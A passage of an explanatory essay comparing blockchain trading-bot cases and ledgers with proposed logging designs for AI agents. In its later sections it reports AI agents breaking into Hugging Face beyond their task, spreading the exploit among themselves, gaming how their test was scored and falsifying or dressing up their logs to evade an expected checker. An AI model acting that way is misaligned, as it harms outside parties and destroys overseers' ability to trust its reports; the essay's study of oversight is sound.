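The relay's failure to check the fields made the theft possible and, by this reasoning, also made the false fields legally unimportant. If the relay had checked them, it would have rejected the header, and the brothers might have been easier to convict of attempted fraud than they were of successful fraud. Prosecutors could answer that the relay did rely on the signature, because it released the block only after receiving one.

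Clarke ruled only that the evidence could not support a conviction for wire fraud and the related charges, not that the scheme was legal. She said the question was not whether the brothers' conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't charged them under.

Prosecutors have little chance of changing the result. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that they can't appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked.

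### Eisenberg and the word "borrow"

In October 2022, Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of Mango Markets, and used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other assets. He called this a successful and legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved a false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote. Eisenberg hadn't lied about his collateral either, because the platform had measured its value automatically.

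In both cases, the lie was supposedly told to a program. A loan officer who asks what a borrower's assets are worth may get a false answer, but Mango's software did not require borrowers to state a value. The ledger could prove exactly what Eisenberg and the contract had sent each other and still contain no false statement.

Prosecutors argued in an appeal filing of 22 December 2025 that this was too narrow. They wrote that to borrow means to intend to repay, and that under Mango's user guide, borrowers were to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They added that banks also use software to approve loans, and that people controlled Mango's program and could pause it, as they did after the theft. These are good objections, because if deceiving a program could never be fraud, a bank that automated its lending would lose much of its legal protection.

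The appeal was possible because a higher court could restore the jury's guilty verdict against Eisenberg. Meanwhile, he was serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators had found when they arrested him in the Mango case.

Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions for a different reason, finding that New York was the wrong place for prosecutors to bring the case. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still retry the trader on those charges.

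The judge's treatment of manipulation was less favorable to traders than his treatment of fraud. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Eisenberg had also affected the price of MNGO on other platforms. The court judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market, and Mango's lack of rules made no difference. The case therefore only partly supports the idea that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a smart contract allows.

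Human traders have also won such cases where no blockchain was involved. WilmerHale discusses Mark Johnson, a former head of currency trading at a large bank, whom a jury convicted of wire fraud in 2017 in a case about trading ahead of a client's order. An appeals court overturned that conviction too. Some of the difficulty in these cases comes from how US law defines fraud rather than from the use of bots.

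### Is it legal to copy a pending transaction?

Neither case required a court to decide whether people may run imitation bots. Legal scholars who think such bots are generally legal begin with the fact that pending transactions are public. A stockbroker who trades ahead of a client uses confidential information and breaches a duty to that client, whereas the operator of a bot that reads the mempool uses information available to everyone and owes the sender no duty. The bot also makes no statement to the sender that could be false. Copying can even help the sender if the copier's transaction makes the original cheaper or more likely to execute.

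The argument has two important exceptions. A bot's operator may be in a different position if it is also a validator, because a validator can choose the order of transactions instead of bidding for a place. The same reasoning seems to apply to a builder that copies a trade it received through a private channel. The sender showed the trade to a particular company for a particular purpose, so it was not visible to everyone.

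The other exception covers bots that copy crimes. Copying a theft that happened in public doesn't give the copier a right to the money. The bots that copied the sBOLD attack took depositors' assets just as the attackers did. However, an imitation bot may copy a theft without anyone having told it to steal, and its operator may find out only later. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to prove intent from what the operator did next, and the ledger is good evidence of whether the operator returned the money or sent it to a mixer.

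Critics object that being able to see an order doesn't make it fair to exploit it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, argued in 2022 that MEV can resemble illegal front-running by brokers. This comparison works better for validators and builders, which users can't avoid, than for an independent bot with no special access.

Another objection is that market manipulation doesn't always require a lie. goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory*, by scholars who have written about the legality of MEV, notes that the court accepted that Eisenberg had used a "manipulative device". The scholars argue that some MEV strategies could count as manipulation because of their effect on prices, even if nobody made a false statement. They also think the absence of platform rules matters a great deal in a fraud case but much less in a manipulation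 case.

On this view, a bot that only copies an arbitrage trade would carry little legal risk, since the trade moves prices back into line. A sandwich attack is riskier, because the bot deliberately worsens the price just before its victim trades. This is still an argument by analogy, because neither Clarke nor Subramanian ruled on sandwich attacks, and the bots that lost money to the Peraire-Buenos came up in court only as victims.

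### Pump.fun and the messages behind the trades

Private lawsuits face the same gap between a trade and its explanation. Pump.fun is a website where anyone can create and sell a token on Solana within minutes. Buyers who lost money sued its operator in a New York federal court in January 2025. They later added companies and organisations behind Solana and Jito as defendants, alleging that insiders had used priority access to buy new tokens cheaply before the public could.

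The ledger lists the first buyers of each token and what they paid. But an early buyer might be an insider or might just have a fast bot, and the two can look identical in the ledger. The buyers who sued also had to connect the trades to the companies and show that people there knew what was happening.

In December 2025, the judge let the buyers expand their complaint after they obtained about 5,000 internal chat messages from a confidential informant. Her decision allowed new allegations but did not establish that they were true, and the case had not reached trial by the end of that year. The trades had been public from the start, but the buyers' lawyers needed an insider to get the messages.

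## What carries over to logs of AI agents' actions

A blockchain's records have to be public because many independent computers must be able to check them. AI agents mostly act on websites and inside company systems, where someone has to decide what to record, who keeps the record and who may read it. Most current proposals would keep the details private.

The experience with trading bots is most relevant where agents compete for something a reader of the log could copy or exploit. It is less useful for judging whether a log is complete, because a ledger entry is the trade itself, whereas an agent log entry is somebody's report of what the agent did.

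### Who would keep the log

An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), suggests that the companies that run agents for users, and the services those agents call on, such as a flight-booking site, should log agents' inputs and outputs. Investigators might get only totals, records without names, or full records, depending on their reasons. The paper proposes limiting access because a log of someone's agent may reveal as much as a log of the person, and governments or companies could use it for surveillance.

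*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The public wouldn't need to know who that is, just as a licence plate doesn't show the car owner's name. The paper also discusses blockchains, but as a way for agents to make binding agreements through smart contracts, not as a model for logs.

More detailed designs followed in 2026. Several were drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and none of these is a standard. The precedent they usually cite is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

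*Right to History* (2026) applies the same method to agents. It uses cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the data behind them. The log's operator combines the fingerprints of all entries, pair by pair, into a single fingerprint. Anyone who has kept a copy of it can detect a change to an old entry. The paper cites earlier research in which the proof needed for such a check took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

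Certificate Transparency is an encouraging precedent because it has led to punishment. In 2015, Google found from the logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. After further problems came to light, Google's browser stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018. Like the validators that lost support on Solana, Symantec had a lasting identity and depended on someone who could exclude it. Website owners also had a strong reason to read the logs, but most people affected by AI agents may not.

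The designs differ in how much they record. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, requires logs to accept only five kinds of event, such as creating or suspending an agent, so an agent's purchases and messages need not appear. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes a signed receipt for every action. Each receipt records the agent, the type of action, the rule that applied and any human approval, but replaces the details with a fingerprint. The receipt's structure follows a draft for auditing trading algorithms. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain to expose later tampering.

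### Ethereum's register of agents

The standard ERC-8004, in use on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, puts information about agents directly on a public blockchain. It provides one register for agents' identities, one for reviews and one for independent checks of their work. These registers don't log agents' actions, and *ERC-8004* doesn't cover payments.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every agent identity and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They could rarely observe what the agents did, because the work happens off the blockchains. They also found no confirmed deployment of the register for independent checks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) had described that register as not yet meaningfully populated.

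| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
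| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An agent's owner can't review it from their own address but can easily open another. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from a common source. This method could wrongly link strangers if the source was an exchange's wallet, so the shares of reviewers flagged may be too high. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels as they moved from agent to agent, which is hard to explain as independent opinion.

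Manipulating a score is cheap. The contract sets almost no limit on a rating's value, so a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce the average of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. Even if ratings couldn't exceed 100, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need only four perfect ones to reach 90. Those four ratings would cost about one cent on Base.

The public record let outsiders detect the suspicious reviews without anyone's permission, but it did not deter the reviewers. Public records did not deter the operators of sandwich bots either, who also had little to lose when researchers counted their attacks.

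### Leaving things out

Every trade on a blockchain creates an entry, because the money moves only when the transaction is added to the ledger. But an AI agent can buy something without anyone logging it.

Toraman's cryptographic receipts can reveal that a record was deleted, but not that an action was never recorded. Each receipt has a number and contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If an operator deletes the second of three receipts, the third no longer fits the first. But if the operator never issues a receipt for the second action, the third action gets the second number and the chain looks complete. Toraman states that a receipt doesn't prove that the agent took no other actions, that its inputs were true, or that anything happened in the real world as a result. An operator that doesn't register its chain with an outside service could also show different chains to different readers.

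Some designs give part of the record-keeping to another party. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator issue the records and an independent custodian keep them, which protects against later changes more than against omissions. In Hood's design, the platform that issued the agent's identity signs the entries, so the agent can't forge or omit them, though the platform still could.

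*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts issued by the party that receives an action. This is probably the best remedy for purchases missing from the buyer's log, since the shop's receipts would expose them. It would fail if the shop also hid the sale.

When agents do work on a blockchain, the record is complete but can be hard to interpret. *The Agent That Can't Prove What It Did* (Antoine, 2026), a post for a company that sells software for reading blockchains, describes a hypothetical dispute over a $10,000 job. The agent and its helpers have left 47 transactions across eight contracts, and nothing in the ledger shows which transactions belong to the job. A draft standard, ERC-8165, would attach the same plan number to each step of a job, although somebody would still have to apply the numbers honestly.

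A list of trades or purchases doesn't show why an agent made them. According to an IETF draft on auditing agents, existing records often fail to show what the user wanted or who had delegated the task. Agent logs could explain more than a ledger does, because many AI models write out their reasoning as they work and an operator can save it. But that text may not reflect what led to the action, and publishing it could reveal far more about the user than a list of purchases would.

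### What others could copy, and whom they could punish

A bot that copies an arbitrage trade takes money its rival would have made. Copying most of an AI agent's actions, such as booking a dentist's appointment, would bring no such profit. But an agent's logs could also reveal information that is valuable to others, such as a supplier's lowest price, a successful negotiating tactic or a newly discovered security flaw.

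Copied attacks are the most serious case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been sharing information on an improvised message board. After one agent found a way in and another posted a reproduction of it, hundreds more abandoned their other work to use it. The copied thefts from the Nomad bridge spread in much the same way. The agents wrote their posts for each other, so an ordinary log of actions might have been less useful to them, but they could clearly act on one another's discoveries within hours.

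If a log contains only completed actions, its readers can't front-run them. Hood mentions separate work on recording what an agent intends to do before it acts. Publishing those intentions immediately would recreate the public mempool, and a seller that saw an agent was about to buy could raise its price.

Misconduct by agents should be easier to punish than misconduct by anonymous bots if a known company or person operates the agents. A shop could close the operator's account, and the operator may have a contract that forbids certain conduct. The judge who acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers noted that Ethereum had no terms of use, whereas most online services do.

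A log entry doesn't necessarily identify anyone. In Toraman's draft, the signer chooses the agent's name, so without a separate list linking names to keys, a reader can establish only which key signed the receipt. Even if the operator is known, a company that earns money from the agent may tolerate its conduct, as builders did with the bot jaredfromsubway.eth.

### A purchasing agent under four designs

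Suppose an agent buys 50 laptops a month for a company that will pay up to $1,000 each. The agent negotiates with three suppliers and gets a price of $900. Its log contains every offer, the final price and the company's limit. Nobody has tested the four designs in the table against each other, so the entries are inferences from evidence on trading bots and other markets.

| Who can read the log | Copying | Tacit cooperation among suppliers | Investigation | Punishment |
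|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at once | Rivals can use the terms immediately | Easiest, because price cuts are obvious | Open to anyone, but omissions remain | Fastest, if the operator is known |
| Everyone, after three months | Limited to terms that are still useful | Harder | Open to anyone, but late | Possible, though money may be gone |
| Everyone, but only fingerprints | Little, if the fingerprints are hard to guess | The log gives little help | Requires the original records | Mostly for altering or withholding records |
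| Auditors only | Little, unless records leak | Auditors may detect it | Detailed, within the access they get | Depends on the auditors' powers |

If the company publishes everything at once, a supplier can read its limit and hold out for nearly $1,000, which would cost the company up to $5,000 a month. Removing the limit from the log would help only for a while, because suppliers could estimate it from the offers the agent accepts and rejects. In the Free Coin auction, one bot probably worked out its rival's bidding rule in much the same way. Other buyers would benefit at first from seeing the $900 price, but a supplier that expects every customer to demand the same discount may stop offering it.

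Immediate publication could also help suppliers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Suppose there are three such buyers and each supplier sells 50 laptops a month at $1,000. Each laptop costs the supplier $850, so each supplier makes $7,500 a month, or $250 a day. A supplier that cut its price to $980 could win all 150 sales and make $650 a day until the others noticed. If they then cut their prices to cost, it would make nothing.

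If the others notice after one day, the supplier gains an extra $400, which a two-day price war would more than cancel. If they notice after 90 days, it gains $36,000, and the price war would have to last 144 days to cancel that. As in the model of bots bidding against each other, slower detection makes undercutting the others more attractive. A supplier that suddenly lost every order would suspect something even without reading a log, so publishing logs matters most when orders are irregular.

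In 1993, for example, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms had charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year. They concluded that the published prices had probably helped the firms avoid competing.

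Fingerprints can hide the prices, but simple ones would be easy to defeat. If a fingerprint covered only a whole-dollar price of up to $2,000, a rival could calculate all 2,000 possible fingerprints and look for a match. Toraman allows a secret key in the calculation to prevent this. Even with a key, publishing whole receipts would reveal the time and type of each action, so a supplier might still learn how often the company buys.

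In a dispute, the company would have to produce the original record, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. If the company refused or said it had lost the record, the fingerprint would prove that a record had existed but not what it contained. A contract or law could penalise the company for failing to produce the record, so that nobody would have to prove what the agent had done.

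### What a delay protects

Investment funds provide quantitative evidence on delayed publication. US mutual funds must disclose their holdings, but until 2004 they had to do so only twice a year. In *Copycat Funds* (2004), Frank, Poterba, Shackelford and Shoven used data from the 1990s to simulate funds that bought whatever a sample of expensive, actively managed funds had just disclosed.

Before expenses, the original funds earned significantly more than the copycats, so the time between disclosures protected part of the value of the original funds' research. After expenses, the copycats earned about as much, and possibly more, because they had no research to pay for.

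In 2004, the US securities regulator began requiring mutual funds to disclose their holdings every quarter, with a delay of up to 60 days. *Better than the Original?* (Verbeek and Wang, 2013) found that copycats then did better relative to the funds they copied. *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues, 2015) found that performance worsened more for better-informed funds. The stocks those funds held also became easier to trade, so the disclosure had some benefit for other investors.

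Like the replay experiments on trading bots, the two copycat studies use simulated portfolios, so they don't account for how large numbers of real copiers would change the prices they paid. Still, both suggest that the delay has to last until the information is no longer useful. A fund may hold a stock for years, so a two-month-old list can still be worth copying. For the purchasing agent, a three-month delay would probably hide a temporary discount until it had ended, but it wouldn't protect a spending limit that the company reviews once a year.

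### What investigators found in private records

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good test of the auditors-only design. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

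These private records allowed a more detailed reconstruction than a list of actions would have. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimated that their records covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

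Most of the records were missing a small amount of activity, and in about 7% the agents had falsified some entries. The investigators found only falsifications that were small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the company's own logs. A second record from the other side of an incident is valuable because the first can be checked against it.

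The agents' reasoning also provides rare evidence of how AI agents respond when they expect their logs to be read. In this case, the expectation deterred one form of cheating but encouraged another. The agents had found a way to produce the answers to their test, but they didn't simply submit them because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They then put a great deal of effort into making their records look legitimate, and at least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering. OpenAI wasn't running such a check.

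OpenAI could have read these records during the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A private log, like a public one, has little immediate effect if nobody is watching it.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. It set the dates, and the seven agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that they had made some decisions about the text partly out of concern that companies might be discouraged from inviting outsiders in.

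*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to data, as one reader pointed out in the comments on the version posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that nobody should call such an investigation independent. That is too harsh, since OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them much more data after they had pointed out gaps. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

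### For and against publishing everything

The best argument for a fully public log is that nobody can choose who investigates or what they may ask. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor the researchers who counted sandwich attacks needed anyone's permission. Someone may also find a problem years later, as researchers did with Tornado Cash users' mistakes. If only auditors have access, a company with something to hide can narrow the questions or refuse to cooperate, unless the law gives auditors a right to the records.

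Few outsiders could afford to read all the records, though. Wijk and colleagues analysed theirs with about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Publishing the records would at least let other people repeat the analysis with different models.

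The first argument against publishing everything is that those who would exploit a public log may read it fastest. In the sBOLD attack, copying bots reacted well before the security firms did. A public log of agents' actions would similarly give attackers and commercial rivals a reason to monitor it constantly, while most of the people it was meant to protect would never look at it. If the log were on a blockchain, users would also lose privacy permanently, because no one could later remove a record of a medical purchase or a private message.

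Publicity could also make the log less complete. A trading bot can hide only its pending trades, but an agent's operator may be able to keep an action out of the log by not recording it or by using a service that doesn't issue receipts. The operator has more reason to do this the more a published entry would help competitors. Receipts from shops and other services would make omissions easier to detect, but those businesses also have prices and customers to protect, and may cooperate only if the details stay private.
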